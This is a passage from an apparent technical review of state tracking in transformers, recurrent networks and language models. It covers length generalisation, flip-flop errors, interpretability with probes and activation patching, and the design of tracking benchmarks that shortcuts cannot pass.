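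Li and colleagues don't explain why this happens. The opposite might have seemed more likely, because working out a document's topics is largely a matter of counting words, and parity is also a count. The Pythia results are consistent with the topics in ordinary text steering language models towards the better algorithm, but pretraining on real text made no such difference to GPT-2. The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they mark token positions, and the experiments don't isolate which difference matters.

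### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A recurrent network avoids much of this because it applies the same update rule at every step, so an example with five updates trains the rule that a sequence of ten will need. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) named this tendency after the induction step in a mathematical proof and measured how strongly different networks show it.

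Their main task was to add a list of numbers and take the remainder after dividing by m. They used nine values of m from 2 to 100 and maximum list lengths from 5 to 30. They compared a six-layer transformer with an LSTM and with a dense state-space model, a recurrent network in which each input selects a full matrix that multiplies the running state. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

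They also varied what the networks got to see of the intermediate results. In one format the training data contained only the final answer. In another the network wrote out all the running totals after reading the whole input. In a third, the aligned format, it gave each running total as soon as it had read the corresponding number, which is the format that Li and colleagues used. These are the smallest sufficient training sets for parity (m = 2) with lengths from 2 to 20:

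| Network | Final answer only | Totals written afterwards | Aligned totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not learned | 744 | about 2,000 |
| LSTM | 64 | about 13,400 | 2 |
| Dense state-space model | 38 | not learned | 2 |

The smallest example counts somewhat understate how much data the networks usually need, since one successful run in 15 was enough. But the gaps widen on harder problems. For addition modulo 5 at the same lengths, in the aligned format, the LSTM needed 80 examples and the transformer about two million. The recurrent networks did badly when they had to write the totals after the input, probably because they must then recall the whole input from a single running state, whereas a transformer can look back at it.

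To find out whether a network reuses what it learns at one length, Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

N₂ is the number of examples needed to train a network on sequences of length 2 only, N₃ is the number for length 3, and so on. N_joint is the number needed to train one network on all these lengths together. κ is above 1 if data from one length helps the network learn the others, and about 1 if the network learns each length from scratch. It is below 1 if training on one length interferes with learning the others, in which case training a separate network for each length takes less data in total.

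The recurrent networks had factors well above 1 in the final-answer and aligned formats, and about 1 when they wrote the totals afterwards. The transformer's factor never rose much above 1. Its lowest was 0.28, for addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, in the written-totals format, which suited it best. It needed about 30 examples when every sequence had ten numbers, but about 1,100 when the lengths varied from 2 to 10. Part of the reason may be that when the length is fixed, each total is always the same distance from the number it depends on. The network can learn that distance, but it is wrong for any other length.

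The sharing factor is indirect evidence, because it measures how much data a network needs and not what happens inside it, but tests on longer sequences support the same reading. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformer never beat chance by more than a few percentage points in any format. The dense state-space model was essentially perfect in the aligned format, and so was the LSTM except in some settings with large m. The transformer's failure was partly to be expected, because its GPT-2 design learns a separate marker for each position and the later markers were untrained. However, small transformers in the style of Pythia and Llama 3, which mark positions differently, showed similar sharing factors, and so did all the networks on S5.

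All of these transformers were small and learned the task from scratch, so the numbers don't apply to large pretrained models. Lee's much larger model, for instance, did well on longer shuffles when it wrote out each state.

Pairwise combination can work well beyond the training lengths if the architecture forces a network to reuse the same combining operation. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tests a model built around a pairwise scan, in which one learned module does all the combining. After training on S5 sequences of 4 to 18 updates, the model kept a very low error rate on sequences of up to 180, while GPT-2 and Mamba, a widely used state-space model, did much worse. An ordinary transformer has to learn the combining operation separately in each layer, which is probably why the associative networks of Li and colleagues failed at a much smaller multiple of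 their training length.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee generalization to longer sequences either. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports large gains on longer sequences only when the network receives the operations and their positions in a suitable form. Larger transformers of fixed depth didn't match those gains, but even the recurrent networks performed near chance on much longer sequences.

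### Flip-flops: errors without any parity

Transformers also make mistakes on a tracking task that doesn't involve parity. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether networks could keep track of a single stored bit. The input is a series of instructions, each with a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the memory unchanged, and "read" requires the network to output the stored bit. After write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, the correct answer to a read is 0. A network can solve the task by looking up the last write, and in theory two transformer layers are enough.

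The training sequences had 512 symbols, and about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". Transformers appeared to learn the task perfectly when the test sequences were of the same kind. Liu and colleagues then tested them on sparse sequences, with 98% "ignore", and dense ones, with 10%. The transformers made scattered errors on both, and the error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. A one-layer LSTM, trained with a twentieth of the data and steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

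On the sparse sequences, attention can spread too thinly over hundreds of irrelevant tokens. That doesn't explain the errors on dense sequences, where the last write is usually close by. Liu and colleagues showed that attention can also settle firmly on the wrong write. When they trained networks to concentrate their attention, errors fell by about a factor of ten, but some of the remaining errors were of this kind. They trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, position markers and training tricks, and no setting reliably removed the errors. Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked far better than anything else, and 6 of the 25 networks trained that way made no detectable errors. They also suggested, but didn't test, that such glitches cause some of the factual slips of large language models.

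Later work has mostly concerned which architectures can solve the task. *PaTH Attention* (2025) proves that two layers of a modified transformer, whose position encoding depends on the input, can solve it with a negligible error rate on long inputs, but the proof doesn't show whether training finds that solution. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that one layer of Gated DeltaNet can hold a flip-flop at fixed precision, and that a stack of such layers can track any system made only of flip-flops. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) points out that the standard task can't test whether a network can restore an earlier state, as an "undo" command would require, because each write destroys the previous value.

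The flip-flop is still in use as one of 16 small tasks on which *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 architectures. The paper's permutation task uses A5, in which every arrangement is even, so computing parity first would not rule out any arrangements. *Tasklets* counts a task as solved at 90% accuracy, so a network that misread one bit in twenty would pass. Liu and colleagues treated anything short of 100% as a failure, because a small error rate compounds when a longer computation uses the memory many times.

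## Finding the mechanism with probes and interventions

Researchers who can read and change a network's activations can often tell apart methods that give the same answers. They usually work in this order:

1. List the algorithms that the network might be using.
2. For each algorithm, work out which facts should be readable at each layer and which activations the answer should depend on.
3. Train a probe at every layer on one set of inputs, and measure its accuracy on inputs held out from training.
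4. Replace or erase activations and record how the answer changes.
5. Find inputs on which the best-fitting algorithm should give a wrong answer, and try them on the unaltered model.

Researchers should make their predictions before they measure, because almost any pattern of probe accuracies is easy to explain afterwards. Li and colleagues did this with networks trained to track permutations, and Tang and colleagues did it with language models reading ordinary text.

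### Reading the state at each layer

A linear probe takes the activations at one position after one layer, computes a weighted sum for each possible answer, and predicts the answer with the highest sum. Training changes the probe's weights but not the network's. Li and colleagues trained two probes at every layer. The state probe predicts the full arrangement at that point in the sequence, and the parity probe predicts only the arrangement's parity.

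Suppose a 12-layer network receives 100 updates. If each layer applied one more update, the state probe would succeed on the first 3 states after layer 3 and the first 6 after layer 6. If the network repeatedly combined updates in pairs, the probe would succeed on the first 8 states after layer 3, the first 64 after layer 6 and all 100 after layer 7. If the network solved the whole problem by counting, as is possible for S3, the probe's accuracy would reach 100% at the same layer for any sequence length.

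The number of readable states doubles with each layer in both the associative and the parity-associative algorithm, so the state probe can't distinguish them. The parity probe can separate the two because it should reach 100% accuracy in an early layer of a parity-associative network, while the state probe still fails on most of the sequence.

### Copying a prefix from one run to another

For their patching experiments, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences, one clean and one corrupted, that differed only in the first update. Each update is a rearrangement, and changing one always changes the final state, so the network's answer has to depend on information from the first position. Patching shows how far along the sequence that information has moved by each layer.

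In prefix patching, the researcher runs the corrupted sequence but, at one layer, replaces the activations at the first t positions with those from the clean run. If those positions still hold all the information from the first update that is needed for the answer, the network switches to the clean answer. If the information has already moved beyond position t, the patch does not change the answer.

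The result is a number called the normalised logit difference. Let x be the clean input, x′ the corrupted one, and ŷ and ŷ′ the network's answers to them. The network's preference for the clean answer on any run is

LD = log p(ŷ) − log p(ŷ′)

and the effect of the patch is

NLD = (LD(x′, patched) − LD(x′)) / (LD(x) − LD(x′))

For example, if LD is 6 on the clean run, −6 on the corrupted run and 3 after the patch, NLD is 9/12, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for the clean answer.

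Li and colleagues derived the following signatures for a sequence of T updates:

| Algorithm | State probe at layer l | Parity probe | Prefix patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | right on l of T states | rises with the state probe, or stays flat | the prefix needed grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel (counting only) | perfect from a fixed layer | perfect from a fixed layer | any prefix works up to a fixed layer, none after it |
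| Associative | right on about 2^l of T states | rises with the state probe, or stays flat | the prefix needed doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | right on about 2^l of T states | perfect from an early, fixed layer | full effect until parity is computed; then about half, with a prefix that doubles per layer |

The "half" in the last row is an average over two kinds of input pair. If the clean and corrupted sequences end in states of the same parity, the patch has to restore only the rest of the state, and the result looks associative. If the parities differ, a patch made after the parity layer comes too late to change the parity, so the network combines the corrupted parity with other information from the clean run. With three cups, it might put the right cup last but swap the other two.

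### What the permutation networks showed

The patching results fell into two broad clusters, one matching the associative signature and the other the parity-associative signature. The probes sorted every network the same way. When Li and colleagues analysed same-parity and opposite-parity pairs separately, both gave the same doubling pattern in associative networks. In parity-associative networks, the opposite-parity pairs gave a nearly parallel pattern, which placed the parity computation at around layers 3 to 5.

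Counting odd updates is enough to compute parity, so Li and colleagues also looked for attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) that focused on odd updates. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd updates than to even ones. On S3, the highest score was 90% in a parity-associative network and 3% in an associative one. On S5, the figures were 84% and 6%.

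These results are good evidence against step-by-step tracking, under which the number of readable states would grow by one per layer. They are weaker evidence for the exact algorithm. Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient", since a network could show the doubling pattern without following the algorithm exactly. In the associative networks, for example, attention formed a tree that reached further back at each layer, as the algorithm requires, but the tree had redundant and crossing branches. The researchers suspect that several trees overlap.

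### A fact missing from the list

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers on many kinds of rearrangement, including A4, where parity is useless because all twelve arrangements are even. The networks had learned a different partial fact, based on the three ways to split four objects into two pairs. Each arrangement in A4 either leaves those three pairings alone or rotates them in one of two directions, which divides the twelve arrangements into three classes of four.

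From position 17 to 100, one network's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time but was the exact state only 24.98% of the time, almost exactly the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the class's four states. Linear probes recovered the class from the activations but were near chance at telling its four states apart. State and parity probes alone would have shown that the network had partial information, but not what that information was.

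Zhang and Li also found partial states in recurrent networks, and confirmed by intervention that the networks used them. They trained six networks on A5, the 60 even arrangements of five objects. At one stage of training, each network's predictions were consistent with tracking the positions of two particular objects and ignoring the other three. Two objects can be placed in five positions in 20 ways, and each placement fits three of the 60 arrangements, so the networks were right about a third of the time.

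The researchers averaged the activations for each of the 20 cases and found the directions in which those averages differed most. Three directions in the running state were enough for four networks, and the other two networks needed seven. The researchers copied only the components along those directions from one sequence, the donor, into a second sequence, and let the network continue with the second sequence's updates. Over the next 50 positions, the predictions matched the result of applying those updates to the donor's two objects in 90.0% to 99.9% of cases. When the researchers copied everything except those directions, the predictions usually still matched the second sequence. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the copied components continued to change correctly with each update instead of affecting only one answer.

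### Boxes: what the model has worked out by the last word

The networks in these experiments had trained only on rearrangements, at least in their final stage of training. Tang and colleagues instead used the seven-box stories described earlier to study language models trained on ordinary text and code. They did most of the work on CodeLlama-13B and checked parts of it on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

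A model might update a record of all the boxes as it reads, or it might wait until the question names a box and then gather the relevant facts. To compare these hypotheses, the researchers trained probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt, "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicted which box held it, if any, and a local probe predicted whether it was in the box that the question named. A third set of probes predicted only whether the text had mentioned the object.

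Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given story, so a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". Tang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on mentioned objects only. On these, the global probes stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12), and the local probes reached about 0.9 (chance was about 0.5). The mention probes also did well. The activations at the last word therefore seem to encode which objects the story mentioned and which are in the queried box, but they don't seem to contain a readable record of where everything is.

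The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks because, even among mentioned objects, most are in some other box. A probe that usually predicted "not here" would still be right most of the time. Recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) are more informative. At the last word, accuracy was 89%, recall 63% and precision 57%. The researchers also trained similar probes at the box numbers in the earlier sentences, to test whether the model computed a box's contents as each change occurred. Accuracy there was 88%, but recall was only 29% and precision 13%.

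The model might still have worked through the changes one at a time across its layers once it reached the question. If so, the box's contents before the last change should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Tang and colleagues trained probes for these previous states, found no such order, and concluded that the models collect the relevant facts in parallel at the end.

This differs from the permutation networks, where successive layers covered longer and longer stretches of updates. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the text. A permutation doesn't name the cup that ends up last, but every sentence in the text names the object it affects, so a model can often answer by finding names and deciding which to leave out.

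### Putting an object in a box

To find out how the models handle "put", Tang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the output of individual attention heads and follows the effect to later parts of the network. It revealed four groups of heads that pass information along in a chain:

- At the box number in the sentence that introduces an object, early heads collect the object's position in the text.
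- At the box number in the question, middle-layer heads look back to the earlier mention of that number and fetch the position.
- At the last word, another group of middle-layer heads receives the position.
- Later heads at the last word use the position to find the object and raise its probability as the next word.

Earlier research found the same kind of chain for objects that never move. In CodeLlama-13B, the early heads in the chain for "put" were mostly different from those in the chain for the opening description, but the later heads overlapped more. Both chains still worked well when the researchers swapped the earliest group of heads between them, so the different heads evidently perform the same function. The chain looks up information without revising an existing record of the box.

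### The removal tag

Removal is harder to study because the correct answer depends on something being absent. Tang and colleagues compared each story with a copy that lacked the removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised most objects' scores as possible next words, but the removed object's score rose much less, so it fell in the ranking. The effect was similar but weaker when the object was removed from a box the question didn't ask about.

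This suggested that the model marks a removed object with a tag. The researchers trained 700 probes, one for each box-object pair, to classify the pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". In a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal from the activations at both the word "jar" and the number "2". They were more accurate at the number, where the activations can encode both the object and its box.

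Tang and colleagues erased the two tags to see which one mattered. They projected the activations so that the probe's weights could no longer pick up any signal, then let the model answer. To rule out edits that merely disrupted the model, they counted an erasure as fully successful only if the answer included the removed object again and kept the other objects in the box. Erasing the tag at the object's name worked in early layers, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object.

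The researchers then tried harder to get an effect at the box number by erasing the tag in many layers at once, pushing the activations across the probe's decision boundary, and strengthening the "exists" signal. None of these brought the object back, so the model seems to rely on a tag that records that a jar has gone but not which box it left.

### Three errors predicted from the tag

If the tag suppresses an object everywhere, the model should fail whenever a removal ought to affect only one box or one moment. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories for each of three such situations, including the case of the two pills described earlier. The failure rate in the table is the share of stories in which the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the tag at the single best layer restored the object.

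| Situation | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes a hat from Box 0; the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0; the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0; the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

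The highest failure rates come from the most ambiguous case. If told to remove a hat from Box 0 when the only hat is in Box 3, a human reader might suspect a mistake and assume that the hat in Box 3 was removed. The test with two pills doesn't have this ambiguity, so it is better evidence that the model fails to link removals to specific boxes.

The prediction in the last row partly failed. Llama-3.1-70B nearly always included the peach after it was put back, so either its tag doesn't suppress the object completely or the later "put" overrides it. Its repair rate is therefore based on only a few failures. CodeLlama-13B did fail, but erasing the tag repaired less than a quarter of its failures. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to put the removal and the return in the right order, and erasing a tag can't help with that.

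The models were also poor at the basic task in this setting. Given only the story, CodeLlama-13B often listed either the objects from the opening description or those added later, but rarely both. This weakness may also explain some of the omissions in the new tests. The repairs are therefore important evidence, because if an object returns when the tag disappears, the tag probably caused its omission.

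It is also unclear how far the results apply to other prompts. On stories with one change to the queried box, Llama-3.1-70B gave the complete correct answer 29% of the time with the bare prompt and 91% with an instruction and two worked examples. In CodeLlama-13B, adding examples also eliminated one side effect of removing an object, a stronger suppression of objects in nearby boxes. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that examples may change the mechanism. But the weaker, general suppression of removed objects persisted in most of the models they tried, with or without examples.

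### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can read the tag at the box number, but the model doesn't use it. This tag was the more readable of the two and also the more useful, because a model that relied on it would have kept the second pill. With only the probe results, a researcher would have concluded that the model connects each removal to the right box and expected it to pass the new tests.

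*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model did a task close to state tracking, reporting the value of a variable when the text also contained competing variables. When the model gave the wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

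The same gap appears in arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read each digit's carry in a sum at every layer tested. But when the researchers pushed the activations along the probes' directions to change a carry, the model's carries didn't change as they should have. The model may represent the carry it uses in another direction, so this result doesn't prove that it ignores carries. A failed intervention is more convincing when the same kind of edit works elsewhere, as it did for the removal tag at the object's name.

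*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal affects behaviour, though for truthfulness, not state. The researchers split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched a true/false probe and once by how strongly the model's output responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

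### Probes that solve the task themselves

A probe may also succeed because it has learned to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. For example, the early layers of a network trained on a permutation task hold the individual updates, and a powerful enough probe with access to all of them could compute the final arrangement. Its accuracy would then not show that the network computes the arrangement. Giving the probe the activations at only one position makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

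*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or what the probe has memorised. The paper studied whether ELMo, a 2018 language model, represents parts of speech such as noun and verb. It added a control task, which gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

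| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

On the real task, the two probes were almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer could learn nearly any labels. Hewitt and Liang made such probes more selective by cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably help.

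Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because the probe can more easily identify the word from that layer and recall its label.

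*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task. Real words can be ambiguous, as "walk" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task each word always has the same label, so the best possible system only has to memorise the labels. The task may therefore reveal little about how a probe would behave on a problem with the structure of real language.

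For state tracking, a control should resemble the real question more closely. With three cups, one could randomly divide the six arrangements into two groups of three and train a probe to tell the groups apart. Parity is one of the ten possible divisions. If the probe did equally well on the other nine, its success on parity would show only that the network represents the six arrangements separately. One could also compare against an untrained network, which has learned nothing about the task.

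### When a linear probe finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the network lacks the information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes did poorly at predicting whether each square was black, white or empty, but non-linear probes did well. This suggested that the network stored the board in a non-linear form.

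A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network represents a piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black piece is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a fixed linear rule for "black" would have to reverse every turn. Linear probes succeeded with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports their accuracy as above 99% from the end of layer four. In the 2023 study, the researchers also added the directions found by the probes to the network's activations. This changed which moves the network treated as legal, so the board it represented affected its output.

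A linear probe can miss parity in a similar way. In some associative networks, Li and colleagues could read the state of the cups with a linear probe but not its parity, even at the final layer. This can happen even though the state determines the parity. Suppose the six arrangements were represented as the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd ones alternating. A linear probe could pick out each corner, since each lies furthest in its own direction, but no straight line would separate the even corners from the odd ones. In the parity-associative networks trained on S3, by contrast, the six arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the even ones at one end and the odd ones at the other, so a plane between the ends separates them.

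*PermuFormer* (2026) found the same difficulty in a transformer trained on several problems about permutations. A permutation's length is the number of pairs of items that are out of order, and its parity is whether that number is even or odd. Linear probes could read the length from the model's first representation of the prompt, but could read the parity only once the model had begun to write intermediate tokens. The parity may still have been present earlier in a form that the probes couldn't use. The researchers mention sensitivity as a possible explanation, as in Hahn and Rofin's work.

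Non-linear probes miss less, but they are also more able to solve the task themselves, and no type of probe avoids both problems. The low accuracy of the global probes for the boxes therefore rules out only a record of all the boxes that a linear probe can read at the last word. The model could still keep a record in a non-linear form or spread over many words. The errors with hats and pills are stronger evidence against such a record, because a model that kept and used an accurate one wouldn't make them.

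### When only the outputs are available

Probing and patching both require access to a model's activations. Companies that offer a model only as an online service generally don't give outsiders this access. A researcher who sees only the model's answers can't erase a tag to test whether it causes an error. They also can't tell a model that never computed the right value from one that computed it but failed to use it, because both give the same wrong answer.

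Outputs alone can still rule out some explanations. Zhang and Li shuffled the earlier updates in a sequence and measured how much the network's predictions changed. In 28 training runs covering seven groups, the predictions barely changed once the sequences were longer than the network could track exactly, so at those lengths the networks made almost no use of the order of the earlier updates. The test works best when the service reports the probability of each possible answer. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

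Side questions can narrow down where a failure occurs. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads a history of swaps and must say where something ends up. Near the length at which each model starts to fail, the test adds two easier questions. One asks which two locations the last swap named, with the full history still in view. The other states the final arrangement, leaves out the history and asks the original question. A model that gets both right but still fails the main task can read the latest event and use a state it has been given, so it probably fails at working out the state. The test asks only five of each side question at each of three lengths, so a single model's results are rough.

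Researchers can also find a mechanism in an open model, then check whether a closed model makes the errors that mechanism would cause. If a commercial model left out the second pill, the error would be consistent with the tag found in CodeLlama-13B but could have another cause. If it answered correctly, it might lack the tag, or it might have a second mechanism that corrects for the tag, as Llama-3.1-70B may have for the returned peach.

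## Designing tracking tests that a shortcut cannot pass

A researcher who sees only a model's answers needs a test in which tracking the state and taking a shortcut lead to different answers. Any design choice can allow a shortcut, whether it concerns the kind or number of updates, the question, the answer options, the wording or the controls.

### Updates that need the earlier state

Overwriting a value lets a model skip every earlier update to it, and increments let a model ignore the order of the updates. Swaps that share a position prevent both shortcuts. Counting can still solve shuffles of three or four objects, so five is a safer minimum.

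An update can also create a shortcut by naming the object it moves. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced the boxes task described earlier. After "Move the shirt from Box H to Box F", a model can place the shirt without knowing the earlier state. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) describes a harder version in which every move reads "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", so the model must already know what Box H holds. The harder version also puts items in only half the boxes, so each item moves more often.

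Even a well-chosen update tests tracking only if it affects the object in question. The original task has seven boxes and between one and twelve operations, so some boxes never change, and a model can answer questions about them correctly by copying their opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore reports accuracy separately for each number of operations that affect the box in question. A single average would mix items that need tracking with items that need only copying.

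### How many updates

A test at one length can't distinguish a method that works at every length from one that fails just beyond the tested length. The five small networks that Li and colleagues trained in stages all had perfect scores at 25 updates, and their scores differed only on longer sequences. The remedy is to test a range of lengths and report accuracy at each. Kim and Schuster did part of this when they trained T5, an older Google model, on the boxes task and then tested it on longer lists of operations. It did worse on the more complex tests but could still track state to some extent.

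Very short shuffles have the opposite problem, since many objects are still where they began. Suppose each update swaps two randomly chosen positions out of five. After T updates, the probability that a given cup is in its starting position is

1/5 + (4/5)(1/2)^T

A model that always answers with an object's starting position would be right 60% of the time after one swap, 30% after three, and 20.1% after ten. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

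The number of updates can also reveal the parity of the final arrangement. If every update is a single swap, every item with 100 updates ends in an even arrangement, so a model can get the parity right without reading any of the updates. Test designers can prevent this by including a random number of even-parity updates in each item. With five cups, "move the first cup to the end" is an even update because it amounts to four swaps.

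### What parity earns on each question

How much parity helps a model depends on the question. The figures below are calculated, not measured in an experiment. They assume that all final arrangements are equally likely, and that the model computes the parity of the answer correctly but otherwise guesses.

| Question | Score from parity alone | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Full order of five objects | 1/60 | 1/120 |
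| Full order of three objects | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Position of one object among n, where n is 3 or more | 1/n | 1/n |
| Order of two objects | 100% | 50% |

Knowing the parity rules out half the arrangements, so it doubles a guesser's chance of getting the full order right. With five objects, the chance rises only from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60, but with two objects it rises from 1 in 2 to certainty. Parity doesn't help when the question is about the position of one object among three or more. Swapping two other cups changes the parity but leaves cup A where it is, so for each position of A, half the possible arrangements are even and half are odd.

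A question about one cup is not much easier, in terms of depth, than a question about all five, even though the model can ignore the other four. If a network of fixed depth could follow any one cup through shuffles of every length, five copies running side by side would give the full order, which would solve the S5 problem. But the narrower question has only five possible answers, so lucky guesses are more common.

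### Errors that cancel

A model can make mistakes along the way and still give the right final answer when that answer has few possible values. For example, if a model tracking whether a lamp is on or off records the wrong change at two button presses, the second error undoes the first and the final answer is correct.

Let r_t be the probability that the model has the right state after t steps. It will be right after the next step if it was right and makes no error, or if it was wrong and makes one:

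r_{t+1} = r_t(1 − e) + (1 − r_t)e

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

r_{t+1} − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(r_t − 1/2)

The model's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by the same factor at each step. It begins at 1/2, because the model knows the starting state, so after T steps

r_T = (1 + (1 − 2e)^T) / 2

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, its answer after 100 steps is right 56.6% of the time. The chance of making no errors in 100 steps is only 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so more than a third of the right answers come from runs with at least two errors.

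Errors rarely cancel when there are many states. If a model tracks the full order of five cups and each error sends it to a random wrong arrangement, its final answer is right 36.8% of the time, barely more than the share of runs without errors. This is a good reason to ask for the full order, even though a model that guesses from parity gains less of an advantage when the question is about one cup.

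When the state has only two values, the tester can also ask about intermediate states. In the lamp example, the chance of being right at all of steps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 is 38.3%, much closer to the true share of flawless runs. Each question should go in a separate prompt that ends at the relevant step. If the model answers them all in one prompt, it can use its earlier answers as written steps, and the test no longer measures unaided tracking. The calculation assumes that the model works step by step and that its errors are independent. A network that combines updates in pairs would fail differently, but a test of the final state alone could still miss its wrong intermediate answers.

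### Answer options

Parity can be far more useful in a multiple-choice question than in an open one. Suppose a test asks for the order of five cups and offers five options, as StateBench does for its own problems. If the four wrong options are random, each has about a 50% chance of matching the correct answer's parity. A model that knows only the parity would discard the options that don't match and guess among the rest. Averaged over the number of wrong options that survive, it would score about 39%, against 20% for guessing among all five.

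Wrong options that are close to the correct answer can make the test easier. If each wrong option is one swap away from the correct answer, it has the opposite parity, so a model that tracks only parity scores 100%. Giving all five options the same parity lowers that model's score to 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

Near misses also create a shortcut that doesn't involve the updates. Two wrong options that are each one swap from the truth differ from it in only two positions but from each other in three or four, so a model could pick the option that most resembles the others. To keep the options alone from revealing the answer, the designer can first choose five arrangements of the same parity and then write five items that all use them as options, with each item ending in a different arrangement.

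A model can still use other partial facts to rule out options, such as the positions of two cups, which some of Zhang and Li's networks tracked. Only three arrangements of a given parity have those two cups in those positions, so the five options can't all share them. Asking for an open answer avoids the problem, and a program can grade it as easily as a letter if the prompt specifies the format.

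### Wording

The way a text refers to objects can make the relevant update easy to find. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on facts that later change, such as which team a cyclist rides for. A simple rule that returns the latest statement containing the full name in the question found the current fact for 99.6% of the 468 test questions.

That rule is right about how the facts change, since each new team replaces the old one and the latest statement about a cyclist gives the current state. But Murshed wanted to measure the difficulty of recognising which statements concerned the same person, and the repeated names made that trivial. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the best simple rule scored 63.0%. A memory system that recognised people only by their exact full names fell from 97.2% to 16.9% when every later mention was short.

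Vocabulary can be a less visible shortcut. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, studied whether models can decide what to do with a stored memory about a user: use it, ignore it, update it or ask the user about it. On their first set of 480 examples, a classifier given only word frequencies chose the right action 89.6% of the time. No example in the set had "ignore" as the right answer, and always answering "use" would have scored 50%.

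The wording of a test can also hide an ability. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models did far better on naturalistic stories than earlier work with boxes had indicated, and that people were far from perfect even on the stories. It suggests that the earlier results may partly reflect the procedural demands of the boxes task, so a model that fails with numbered boxes may still be able to follow characters in a story. But ordinary knowledge about what people usually do can help with a story, so a good score there needs its own checks. Putting the same problem into several formats, as StateBench does, at least shows how much a score depends on wording.

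### Items in pairs

A strong control is to write pairs of items that differ in one update that changes the answer, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always gives the same answer may get half the items right, but it can't get both items in a pair right.

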